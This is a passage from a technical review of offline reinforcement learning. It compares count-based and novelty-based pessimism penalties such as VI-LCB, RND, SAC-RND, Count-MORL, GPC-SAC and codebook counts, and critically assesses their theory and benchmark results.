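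For pairs with no visits, any positive pseudo-count is infinitely too high. Treating these pairs as visited once, as VI-LCB does, makes the ratio finite but may not make it useful. In the pump and valve example, κ would be 375 and β would have to be 19 times larger. The two normal states have 500 visits each but the same pseudo-count, 375, as the combination that might burst the pipe. Their penalty would therefore rise from 0.045β to β, the same as for that combination. The guarantee would hold, but the penalty would no longer distinguish tested states from untested ones.

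An offline penalty needs counts of state-action pairs because a count of states alone doesn't distinguish between tried and untried actions. If an agent has visited a state 1,000 times and always taken the same action, the state count is 1,000 even for actions it has never tried there.

### Coverage and the amount of data

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well a dataset covers the best policy by single-policy concentrability, written C*. Let d*(s, a) be the share of time that the best policy spends on a pair, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) the probability that a record in the dataset concerns that pair. C* is the smallest number for which

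d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C*

for every pair. If the data come from the best policy itself, C* is 1. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the data, C* is at least 5. If the data can never include a pair that the best policy needs, C* is infinite. Earlier theory often required good coverage of every possible policy, which is a far stronger demand.

C* turns the pessimism guarantee into a rate. In a dataset of n records, a pair appears nμ times on average, which is at least nd*/C*. Substituting this count into the penalty β/√N and averaging over the best policy's path gives at most β√(SC*/n), where S is the number of states. The table omits constants and logarithms.

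| Problem | Loss with a count penalty | Lowest worst-case loss of any method |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one decision, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/n) | √(C*/n) |
| Several states, one decision | √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n | √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n |
| Many steps | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵n)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³n)) + S/((1 − γ)²n) |

The two results in the last row differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the amount of data, which is 100 when γ = 0.9. Rashidinejad and colleagues expect a penalty based on variance to close this gap. Hoeffding's margin assumes that outcomes vary as widely as possible. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, describes a Bernstein penalty of roughly √(Var/N), which instead uses Var, the estimated variance of the reward plus the next state's value. If the possible range is 10 but the standard deviation is only 1, this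 penalty is about ten times smaller, the same reduction that a hundred times as much data would give. The designer needs an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty as well as a count, and that estimate can be wrong when N is small. For example, two rewards of 1 in two trials have an observed variance of zero, so practical formulas add terms that keep the penalty positive.

For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal amount of data is about

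H³SC*/ε² episodes

where ε is the loss in total reward that the designer will accept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state it as H⁴SC*/ε² individual steps, since each episode has H of them. They reach this rate for ε up to 1/H with a form of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty and reduces the variance of its updates. Without the variance reduction, their method needs up to H² times as much data.

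With H = 10, S = 100, C* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 million episodes. Halving ε quadruples this number, and doubling H multiplies it by eight. The number of actions doesn't appear in the formula because the agent needs good data only on the actions the best policy takes. More actions can still raise C*, since a dataset of random actions spreads its records over all of them.

### Whether pessimism is the only good rule

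Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute the claim that these results single out pessimism. They study problems with one decision and choose the action with the highest value of

average reward + α/√N

A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an exploration bonus, although the agent cannot explore. All three rules are provably minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so for fixed counts, no rule has a much lower loss in its own worst case than these three have in theirs.

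The tie results from considering the worst case. Once the counts are fixed, the rewards can be anything, so the best action may be the one with the fewest records, which no rule can reliably identify. The limit on the loss therefore depends on the smallest count, which is 2 in the two-action example. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting C*. The disagreement is about which problems to consider, so both sets of theorems can be true.

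Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. If the second action in the example always gives a reward of 1, the cautious agent loses 0.4 by choosing the first. If the second action gives an average reward of 0.3, the greedy agent loses 0.3 by choosing the second.

They nevertheless offer two arguments for pessimism. The first is that pessimism requires less of the dataset. A lower confidence bound works well if the dataset has many records of one good action, while an optimistic rule needs many records of every action worse than some good one. Suppose there are ten actions, of which five chosen at random have unlimited records and the others have one each. The theoretical limit on the loss is then lower for the pessimistic rule in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. With only two actions, the figure is 50 per cent. These figures compare limits rather than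 actual losses, but simulations showed the same trend as the number of actions grew. The optimistic rule did better when the dataset had few records of the good actions.

In their second argument, they judge each loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By that standard, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. The standard favours pessimism almost by construction, since the best action's value is easy to estimate when that action has many records. A designer who adopts this standard assumes that whoever collected the data often chose well. That assumption is reasonable for records of skilled operators but weaker for data from a poor policy.

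### When imitation is enough

If the data come from an expert, the agent can ignore the rewards and copy the recorded actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, with a single decision, this can beat a count penalty by a wide margin. If each record has an 80 per cent chance of containing the best action, the chance that it is not the most common action in 100 records is below one in a billion. The guaranteed limit on the error of the lower confidence bound method shrinks only like 1/√n, where n is the number of records. But copying fails if the best action makes up less than half of the data, and no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. With several states, copying the most common action can fail even when C* is below 2, because the expert's mistakes may be concentrated in a few states.

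Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, make the comparison for problems with many steps in which the total reward is at most 1. Here H stands for 1/(1 − γ). Apart from constants and logarithms, the limits on the loss are

imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/n

count penalty: √(C*SH/n) + C*SH/n

When C* is exactly 1, no method can do better than SH/n in the worst case, so imitation is optimal. When C* is above 1, the first term in the limit for imitation does not shrink with more data. With S = 100, H = 100 and C* = 1.002, both limits are about 0.11 after a million records. After 100 million records, the limit is 0.10 for imitation and 0.01 for the count penalty.

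Kumar and colleagues also claim that a penalised agent with noisy data can beat imitation of an expert on long tasks. Their theorem bounds the loss at order √H, but this is uninformative because the total reward is at most 1, so no loss can exceed 1. Their experiments are better evidence. In small grid worlds, imitation did best when C* was 1, and the penalised agents did much better when the starting positions differed from those in the data. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, imitation of an expert succeeded 15 to 33 per cent of the time, while conservative Q-learning succeeded 86 to 92 per cent of the time with the same amount of noisier data. Conservative Q-learning is a pessimistic deep method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions without counting visits. With expert data and no careful tuning, it was often no better than imitation.

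### A test on FrozenLake

*Position*, a workshop paper by Zighem and Vie (2026), compares VI-LCB with a neural network trained on small, randomly generated decision problems whose best policies can be computed exactly. For a new problem, the network receives a table with the visit count, average reward and transition frequencies of every state-action pair, and outputs a policy without further training. No penalty is specified, so the network has to learn from its training problems how far to trust estimates based on few visits.

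The test problems were simple grid mazes and FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice while avoiding holes and may slip on every move. The network and VI-LCB received the same statistics from a dataset of random moves. Both reached the best policy as the dataset grew, and the network remained competitive with VI-LCB throughout. Both needed only a few episodes in the mazes. They needed more in FrozenLake, because random moves rarely get past the holes to the goal.

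The results are averages over eight runs on very small problems. Zighem and Vie set the penalty coefficient to 0.1 because that value worked best on FrozenLake. This choice favours VI-LCB on FrozenLake, but perhaps not in the mazes. They also chose the network's depth after seeing how it performed on the test problems, although they describe it as free of task-specific tuning. A designer with only a fixed dataset could not make either choice this way, because both depend on measuring how well the resulting policies perform.

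## Subtracting novelty bonuses in deep offline learning

VI-LCB can penalise every state-action pair because it keeps a table and updates every entry, including those for unrecorded actions. A deep agent trains its Q-network only on recorded pairs. Its values for all other pairs are extrapolations, and a penalty lowers them only if the designer applies it in the right place. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) worked out where to apply the penalty. They call the method anti-exploration because it subtracts the novelty bonus that an exploring agent would add.

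### Where to put the penalty

For each record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) towards a target. The obvious way to make the agent cautious is to subtract the bonus b from the recorded reward:

r − b(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over next actions a′. This does almost nothing. The pair (s, a) comes from the dataset, and a novelty model trained on that dataset gives it a bonus near zero. The danger comes from a′, which may be an action that nobody tried in s′. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus there:

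r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Suppose a recorded transition has a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the recorded action is worth 5, but the network wrongly values an untried action there at 20. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the target is 18. If the bonus is 0.01 for recorded state-action pairs and 18 for the untried one, subtracting it from the reward lowers the target only to 17.99, while subtracting it from the value of each next action lowers the target to 4.49, close to the correct 4.5.

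With a true visit count, even a pair recorded once would get a penalty of β/√1 rather than zero. In continuous problems, however, nearly every recorded pair occurs exactly once, so the penalty would be about the same for all of them. It would still not apply to the untried action.

Novelty can be useful in the reward if the novelty model is trained on only part of the data. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains random network distillation (RND) only on transitions from an expert and uses its error to score the rest of the dataset. The error then varies with how closely each transition resembles the expert's.

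### When the two targets agree

In exact dynamic programming, the program knows the rewards and transitions and updates every pair. The two targets then lead to the same policy. Let Q₁ be the values with the penalty in the reward, and define Q₂ = Q₁ + b. Adding b to both sides of the first equation below gives the second:

Q₁(s, a) = r − b(s, a) + γ E[max Q₁(s′, a′)]

Q₂(s, a) = r + γ E[max (Q₂(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))]

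E is the average over next states. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q₂ − b also picks the one with the highest Q₁, so both versions maximise the expected discounted sum of r − b.

This argument fails for a network trained on a fixed dataset. Training never updates Q₁ at an untried pair, so it never subtracts b there, and Q₁ can stay as high as the network extrapolates. The second target subtracts the bonus for the untried pair directly. The agent must also subtract the bonus when it chooses actions, because Q₂ does not include the penalty for the current action.

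Rezaeifar and colleagues also connect anti-exploration to an older approach that keeps the learned policy close to the one that collected the data. They use the bonus to define a policy that takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(−βb(s, a)/τ), so familiar actions are more likely than unfamiliar ones. They penalise the agent for departing from this policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes the second target above, provided every state in the dataset has at least one action with a bonus of zero.

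### The optimistic mirror image

Exploring agents have the same problem in reverse, since a bonus added to the reward applies only to actions they have already taken. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. Q-networks usually start with outputs near zero. If an agent that always takes the highest-valued action tries the worse one first, that action's value rises above zero and the agent never tries the other. Adding a count bonus to the reward raises the worse action's value even further.

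Their algorithm, OPIQ, adds a count term to the Q-value itself:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

The constants C and M set how large the term is and how fast it shrinks. With C = 10 and M = 2, an untried action has a Q⁺ of 10. An action tried once that paid 0.1 has a Q⁺ of at most 2.6, leaving aside any bonus in the reward, so the agent tries the other action next. OPIQ uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to form the target, which for one step is

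r + β/√N(s, a) + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Using Q⁺ in the target makes the agent return to states where it still has untried actions. Anti-exploration subtracts the novelty bonus in the target instead of adding it, and removes the bonus from the reward.

Rashid and colleagues proved that a tabular version of OPIQ is efficient, and that it can fail badly on simple problems if it chooses actions by plain Q-values or drops the reward bonus. They tested a deep version with hashed counts in a maze that the agent saw as an image. A DQN agent with only the reward bonus did not find the goal, but adding Q⁺ only to choose actions was enough for it to succeed. On Montezuma's Revenge, with counts of shrunken frames, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms within 50 million frames, more than any method it was compared with, though in only four runs.

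### Why the action must be part of the count

A penalty that depended only on the next state would be the same for every a′. It would lower the value of s′ but would not change which action looks best there:

max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′)] = max Q(s′, a′) − b(s′)

In the numerical example above, the agent would still choose the untried action. The state s′ also comes from the dataset, so its own penalty would be small.

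Exploring agents can often rely on state counts alone, as Tang and colleagues found, because they try most actions anyway and see the results. An offline agent has to consider both the state and the action to judge whether the data support its prediction.

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, tested how RND responds to a change of action. RND trained on states alone did not respond, but a version that also received the action, next state and reward did. That version suits the thesis's purpose of selecting recorded experience to pass between agents. It could not score an untried action in an offline target, because the action's next state and reward are unknown.

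### The autoencoder bonus

Rezaeifar and colleagues tested anti-exploration with TD3, an actor-critic method in which an actor network chooses the action and a critic network estimates its Q-value. This suits robot control, where an action is a list of real numbers and the program can't check every possible action to find the one with the highest Q-value. The program subtracts the bonus both in the critic's target and when it trains the actor.

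Their bonus comes from a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder turns a state and action into a random code of 12 numbers, and a decoder tries to recover the action from the code and the state. The bonus is the squared error

b(s, a) = β ‖a − â‖²

where â is the recovered action. In some of the test problems an action has only six numbers, so the code is long enough to hold a perfect copy of it. Randomness in the code and a training penalty on the information it carries discourage such copying. The decoder therefore has to rely on which actions usually occur in each state, and it recovers unusual ones badly. The error does not estimate a number of visits. Two actions that the decoder recovers equally well get the same penalty, even if one has a single similar record and the other has a thousand.

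RND, the natural choice for the bonus, did poorly in their experiments. To compare it with the autoencoder, the researchers took recorded state-action pairs for a simulated two-legged walker and replaced the actions with random ones, actions from other records or noisy copies. The autoencoder's error was mostly higher for the altered actions and grew with the amount of noise, while RND's error was about the same for recorded and altered actions. The researchers suggest that RND works well on images because random convolutional networks extract meaningful features, and that this advantage does not carry over to continuous control.

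They then tested the agent on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. D4RL scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The agent averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning. On 12 datasets for a robotic hand, it averaged 42.6 and conservative Q-learning averaged 40.3. The agent's lead on the hand datasets comes from expert data and pen-spinning. On data from human operators or their imitators, it scored about zero on every task except pen-spinning.

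### The dispute over random network distillation

Nikulin and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same walker data and got the opposite result. Their RND simply concatenated the state and action, yet its error clearly separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones, about as well as the disagreement among 25 trained critics did.

The only relevant difference they found in the published code was the size of the predictor, the network that learns to copy the fixed random one. Rezaeifar and colleagues' predictor had two fewer layers than the fixed network. A predictor that is too small keeps a large error even on familiar pairs, which would hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar actions. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper does not list its RND settings.

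RND still gave poor results when Nikulin and colleagues used it as a penalty. They suspected that the actor could not find actions with a low penalty, so they removed the critic and trained the actor almost entirely to minimise the penalty. Recorded actions have the lowest penalties, so a successful actor should come to imitate the data. They compared four ways of combining the state and action in the fixed network:

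- Concatenation joins the two into one list.
- Gating passes each through its own layer and multiplies the results number by number.
- A bilinear layer uses products of state and action components.
- FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) processes the action and uses the state to rescale and shift the intermediate results.

FiLM replaces an intermediate result h, computed from the action, with u(s) × h + v(s), where u and v are functions of the state s. These functions can be learned, but in the fixed network they are random.

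Only FiLM let the actor reduce its penalty to the level of the recorded actions. With the other three designs, the penalty stayed much higher, and the actor's choices could even move away from the data. Even plain concatenation had detected unfamiliar actions, so the way the action enters the fixed network mattered mainly for whether the actor could learn to avoid the penalty.

A toy problem with two-dimensional actions suggests why. The actor improves by following the slope of the penalty. With concatenation, the slope pointed towards the recorded actions only when the actor was already close to them, whereas with FiLM it pointed towards them from everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis for larger problems. They later found that bilinear layers throughout the fixed network worked about as well as FiLM but needed more computation.

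The predictor's design mattered too. With FiLM in the fixed network, average scores on six locomotion datasets, with three runs per dataset, were 100 for a bilinear predictor, 95 for FiLM, 90 for concatenation and 67 for gating. The researchers chose the bilinear predictor and kept it about the same size as the fixed network. A larger predictor sometimes matched the fixed network's output even for unfamiliar actions, which would make those actions look familiar.

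### Comparison with ensembles of critics

The final method, SAC-RND, adds this penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards some randomness in the policy. The main alternatives train many critics on the same data. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SAC-N uses the lowest estimate from N critics in its target and often needs a large N to be stable. EDAC adds a training term that makes the critics differ more, so fewer are needed.

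| Method | Number of critics | Locomotion, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | No ensemble | 70.2 | 50.6 |
| SAC-N | Up to 500 | 82.5 | – |
| EDAC | Up to 50 | 82.9 | – |
| RORL | Up to 20 | 85.7 | 65.2 |
| SAC-RND | 2 | 82.3 | 76.6 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. MSG, the best ensemble on this task, scored 83.6.

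Nikulin and colleagues describe SAC-RND as only slightly behind RORL on locomotion, with an average of 85.2 against RORL's 85.7. But their RORL average leaves out three datasets on which SAC-RND did well. On the 15 datasets in the table, which have scores for every method, RORL leads by 3.4 points. SAC-RND still matches the two older ensembles.

The saving in computation depends on the size of the ensemble. On one graphics processor, a million training updates took 20 minutes with SAC-RND, 21 with ten critics, 30 with 20 critics and 424 with 500. SAC-RND is about 20 times as fast as the largest version of SAC-N but only about one and a half times as fast as an ensemble of 20 critics. These networks were small, and Nikulin and colleagues argue that even ten critics would be impractical if each had 80 million parameters.

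SAC-RND also needs careful tuning. The researchers tried 11 penalty weights on each locomotion dataset and kept the best, which ranged from 0.1 to 25 across datasets. They estimate that a user would have to try at least five trained policies in the real environment to get satisfactory results, a serious requirement for a method meant for cases where trial and error is unsafe. Rezaeifar and colleagues also tuned by measured score, but they used one pair of weights for all locomotion tasks.

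Yang and colleagues cite later runs in which SAC-RND averaged 61 on AntMaze, well below the 76.6 originally reported. That original average came from four runs per dataset, and on one maze the standard deviation was 36 points.

### Why prediction gain does not fit

A density model could in principle supply a true pseudo-count for the penalty, but prediction gain is awkward to use on a fixed dataset. The derivation assumes a single pass over the data, while offline training usually makes many. If a table of frequencies went through the dataset 100 times, a pair with 3 records would get a count of 300, and its penalty would be ten times too small. Dividing by the number of passes would correct the table's count, but a neural network has no such simple correction, because how much it changes on a further step depends on its step size and on how close it is to convergence.

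Prediction gain also needs a trial update of the density model for every action the agent considers. An exploring agent can keep the update because it has seen the frame, but an offline agent has to undo it. Otherwise, the model would learn the untried action as if it were in the data, and the action would look more familiar each time the agent considered it.

Prediction gain would require billions of trial updates. Nikulin and colleagues used 3 million training steps with 1,024 records each on the locomotion tasks, so the targets alone required about 3 billion novelty scores, and training the actor required as many again. RND computes each score with a forward pass through two small networks. Prediction gain would need a separate temporary copy of the model's changed weights for each score. Training the actor would also require differentiating through the trial update to find how the penalty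 changes with the action.

### Newer penalties from a single model

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, study why RND can give low errors to unfamiliar inputs. When they trained it on points arranged in a ring, its error was as low in the empty middle as on the ring. Driving data could have a similar gap if every driver passed an obstacle on the left or the right. Steering straight ahead lies between the recorded actions, so a cautious agent might treat it as familiar.

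Their analysis assumes a very wide predictor and a random target with infinitely many outputs. The error at an input x is then

k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A K Aᵀ

where k measures how strongly the target's values at two inputs vary together, X is the set of training inputs and K holds the values of k among them. A holds the weights with which the predictor combines the values it has learned to guess the value at x. With a single training input, k(x, x) = 1 and a predictor that carries the learned value over unchanged, the error is 2(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the target's values at the two inputs. If the target changes slowly and c is 0.95, the error is only 0.1, although the predictor has never seen x. If c is 0.14, the error is 1.7.

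RND's fixed network and predictor usually have the same design, so the fixed network mostly produces patterns that the predictor extrapolates easily. Jeong and colleagues replace the fixed network with random cosine waves, √2 cos(ω · x + φ), where ω is a random frequency and φ a random phase. The designer chooses a length scale α, which sets the correlation between the waves' values at two inputs a distance d apart to exp(−d²/(2α²)). At a distance of 1, the correlation is 0.95 when α = 3 and 0.14 when α = 0.5, the two cases above.

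A very small α makes everything look new, including harmless variation. If ten inputs are pure noise, each with a standard deviation of α, two observations of the same situation have an average correlation of only 0.004. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the noisy-TV problem, and suggest using a larger α for inputs known to be irrelevant.

Both α and the penalty weight were tuned for each dataset. In a later check, at least one of three settings for α (a half, a third or a fifth of the median distance between data points) matched the best tuned value on each of 17 datasets, though a designer would still have to choose among the three.

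The table compares the paper's method with three others that do not use ensembles. ReBRAC penalises the distance between the agent's action and the recorded one and has no novelty model.

| Method | Locomotion, 15 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| SAC-RND, later runs | 79.4 | 61.0 |
| Several random targets, Yang and colleagues | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| Random waves, Jeong and colleagues | 85.0 | 76.6 |

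On locomotion, random waves nearly match RORL's score of 85.7 without the ensemble that RORL uses. On AntMaze, ReBRAC, which uses a simple distance, does as well as random waves. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, and none of those methods is newer than 2024. The results show progress over earlier novelty penalties, but not how the method compares with the best offline methods of 2025 and 2026.

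Some newer methods don't measure novelty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to recorded actions and trains the Q-network on the altered actions too, lowering each target in proportion to the squared distance from the original action. The network therefore trains on unrecorded actions instead of relying on extrapolation. Since the penalty uses the distance from one record at a time, it does not reflect how many similar records the dataset contains.

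## Hashed, gridded and codebook counts as penalties

Three methods explicitly count the records that support an action, whereas the novelty scores that deep offline methods subtract don't estimate this number. The three methods use a hash function, a grid or a set of learned codebooks to turn each continuous state-action pair into a discrete code. They then count the records that share the code and penalise pairs with low counts. In each case, an untried action can be credited with records that have little to do with it, because they share its code.

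### Hash codes in a learned model

Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, apply counts to model-based offline learning, where the agent practises in a simulation learned from the dataset. Their method, Count-MORL, trains neural networks to predict the next state and reward. The agent starts from a recorded state, takes 5 or 20 simulated steps, and trains on batches that are 95 per cent simulated and 5 per cent real. The simulation is least reliable where data are sparse, so Count-MORL replaces each predicted reward r̂ with

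r̂ − β/√n̂(s, a) if n̂(s, a) > 0, and r̂ − β otherwise

where n̂ is the estimated count. Subtracting a penalty from recorded rewards achieves almost nothing, but here the penalty can go in the reward because the simulated steps include states and actions that the dataset lacks.

The code comes from an autoencoder that takes a hidden layer of the prediction network as input. Rounding the outputs of the autoencoder's narrow layer gives 16 to 80 bits, depending on the dataset. The autoencoder finishes training before counting begins, so the codes stay fixed. State-action pairs that the prediction network represents similarly tend to share a code, which suits a penalty for prediction errors. But if an untried action has the same code as 100 records, its penalty is 0.1β instead of β.

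Count-MORL has five prediction networks, each with its own autoencoder, so it produces five counts for every state-action pair. It uses their average, or the average plus or minus half a standard deviation. Subtracting the half deviation worked best on data from a random policy, and adding it worked best on data that included expert behaviour. Kim and Oh explain that the penalty for unseen pairs is fixed at β, so lowering the counts of recorded pairs makes the penalty for leaving the data relatively smaller. A more cautious count can therefore make the agent more likely to leave the data.

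Averaging also creates an anomaly in which a nonzero count can raise the penalty. If one network gives a count of 1 and the other four give 0, the average is 0.2 and the formula subtracts 2.24β, more than twice the penalty when all five give 0.

Count-MORL averaged 78.8 on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, and the best other method in the paper averaged 68.9. Kim and Oh chose the code length, the number of simulated steps, β and the type of count separately for each dataset. The type of count mattered little, since using the higher count on every dataset would have given an average of 78.0. In the best settings, a code typically covered 5 to 10 records, so the usual penalty for a recorded pair was between 0.32β and 0.45β.

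### What the Count-MORL guarantee covers

Kim and Oh first bound the error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. With n records of a pair, the error is at most

√(2 ln(|M|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |M| is the number of candidate models and one candidate must be exactly right. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.45 at 100 records. With fewer than 20 records it exceeds 1, the largest error possible, so they cap it at 1.

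Their main theorem then limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one:

loss ≤ (2γR / (1 − γ)²) × (E[Ĉ] + ε)

R is the largest possible reward. Ĉ is the capped error bound computed from pseudo-counts, averaged over the pairs that the best policy would visit in the learned model. ε is the largest difference, over all pairs, between Ĉ and the same bound computed from true counts.

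With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 19,800R, although no loss can exceed 200R. The theorem is therefore informative only if E[Ĉ] and ε add up to about 0.01 or less. This is practically impossible in a continuous problem, where nearly every pair has a true count of zero and a single unrecorded pair that shares a code with many records brings ε close to 1. Pseudo-counts are meant to generalise across similar pairs, but doing so makes ε too large for the guarantee to be informative. The proof also has a smaller gap, because it applies a single-pair bound to all pairs at once without tightening δ.

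### Cutting each dimension into cells

*Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Huang, 2024) makes its codes without a neural network. Its method, GPC-SAC, divides the recorded range of each state and action variable into equal cells, combines the cell numbers into one integer, and keeps a count for each integer.

Grids grow quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of 20 variables into ten cells makes 10²⁰ cells in total, and a million records can occupy at most one in every 10¹⁴ of them. Shen and Huang limit the problem in two ways. Because training uses only recorded states, their program can store the states' codes in advance and process only new actions. They also use fewer cells per variable when the action has more variables.

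| Task | Action variables | Cells per variable | Action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 2 | 30 | 900 |
| Hopper | 3 | 15 or 25 | 3,375 or 15,625 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 5 or 7 | 15,625 or 117,649 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 6 | 46,656 |
| Robotic hand | 24 to 28 | 1 | 1 |

With a single cell per variable, all actions within the recorded range have the same count in a given state, so the agent can't use the penalty on the robotic hand to tell which of these actions to avoid.

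Combining the cell numbers into one integer can cause further overcounts. Shen and Huang acknowledge that an action outside the recorded range may get the same integer as a common pair. They space the integers so that such collisions involve only actions far from the data, which the policy should rarely choose. However, their printed formula, possibly because of a misprint, also allows collisions within the recorded range. With five cells per variable, it multiplies the first cell number by 2 and the second by 6, so cell 3 of the first variable and cell 1 of the second both give 6.

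The penalty enters through extra training examples. For a recorded state s, the current policy proposes an action a, and the program trains Q(s, a) towards

max(Q(s, a) − c √(ln T / n(s, a)), 0)

where c is a constant and T is the number of training rounds so far. Actions proposed for the next state get a tenth of this penalty. The target is always the current value minus the penalty, so every update pushes the value down again. The penalty thus sets how fast the value falls, not how far it ends up below the estimate. Only the floor at zero and the ordinary training on recorded pairs stop the fall, so the result is not a lower confidence bound like that of VI-LCB.

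Shen and Huang prove that, with high probability, some multiple of their penalty is at least as large as the error in a one-step value estimate. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known continuous features, that the state and action spaces are bounded and that the cells are small enough. For one supporting argument, they also assume that errors are normally distributed. They claim to assume less than other pseudo-count methods do.

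The theorem leaves the size of the multiple unspecified, so it establishes almost nothing. If value errors are bounded, a large enough multiple of any penalty with a positive lower bound will be at least as large as the errors, even if the whole space is one cell. Smaller cells would bring the count closer to the local density of data, but most would be empty.

GPC-SAC averaged 78.5 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, which uses the disagreement among ten critics. A training round took 48 seconds with GPC-SAC, 42 with plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and 179 with PBRL. On the HalfCheetah data from a random policy, GPC-SAC had the best score in the comparison, 31.0. However, the listed penalty coefficient for that dataset is 0, so the counts had no effect on that score.

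### Counting sequences of codebook labels

*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the grid with a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQVAE), a network that represents its input using a fixed set of vectors. The encoder turns a state and action into 64 numbers and splits them into four blocks. Each block has its own codebook of 256 vectors and gets the label of the nearest one. The four labels form the code, so there are about 4.3 billion possible codes however many variables the task has. The codes share a fixed set of counters, which, like the count-min sketch, can overcount but never undercount.

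In an ordinary VQVAE, training moves only the nearest vector in a codebook, so vectors that are rarely nearest stay unused. The paper therefore adds fuzzy clustering, in which each encoded block moves all the vectors in its codebook, with weights proportional to 1/distance². Vectors at distances of 1, 2 and 4 would get weights of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. In a test with eight codebooks, fuzzy clustering raised the share of vectors used from about 60 per cent to nearly 100.

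The clustering affects only where the vectors lie. The count still depends on which vector is nearest, so the method has the same boundary problem that the paper criticises in grids.

The decoder receives the state directly and has to reconstruct only the action, so training does little to make the encoder record the state in its code. An action that is common in some states could then have a high count in a state where it was never tried.

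The codebook method averaged 83.3 on the 15 locomotion datasets and beat GPC-SAC on 13 of them, not 14 as stated in the paper's text. It also scored much higher on the two larger Maze2D mazes, with 179.2 against 103.7 on the medium maze and 231.7 against 134.3 on the large. The paper claims an advantage on the robotic hand as well, but in its own figures the codebook method averages 102.9 on the three expert datasets, below GPC-SAC's 105.1.

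All the ablations of the learned policy used one dataset, HalfCheetah expert. Training failed with one or two codebooks and worked about equally well with four or eight. It also failed without fuzzy clustering, which the paper attributes to the unused vectors. The unused vectors can't be the whole explanation, because four codebooks with 60 per cent of their vectors in use still allow more than 500 million codes.

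The method used 0.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 1.3 for GPC-SAC, but each step took slightly longer, at 0.56 milliseconds against 0.46.

### A penalty that grows with training time

The codebook method applies its penalty in the same way as GPC-SAC but changes the formula to

β ln(t) / √n(s, a)

where t is the training step. The stated aim is a penalty that is large early in training, to keep the policy conservative, and smaller later. The factor ln(t) does the opposite. For a pair with a count of 100, the penalty is zero at the first step, 0.69β after a thousand steps and 1.38β after a million.

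The penalty could still shrink if the count rose fast enough. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, ln(t) doubles, so the count would have to more than quadruple. Both papers describe counts that rise during training. But because the dataset is fixed, the counts could only rise by including the same records again or the policy's own proposals, neither of which adds evidence about what an action does.

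The logarithm comes from exploration theory. Shen and Huang start from Hoeffding's inequality and choose a failure probability of 1/T², which gives a margin of √(ln T/n). An exploring agent collects more data as T grows, so the margin can shrink even though the required confidence rises. An offline agent's data is fixed, so raising the required confidence widens the margin.

### The Morse-network penalty

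Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, penalise novelty in a learned model without counting. A Morse network f maps each state-action pair to a point, and the pair's familiarity depends on how close that point is to a fixed target point z:

M(s, a) = exp(−λ ‖f(s, a) − z‖²)

M is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance from it. Training raises M for recorded actions and lowers it for actions drawn uniformly at random. The penalty is −log M, which equals λ times the squared distance. The method, MoMo, subtracts this penalty from the next action's value when computing the Q-network's training target, and again when training the policy.

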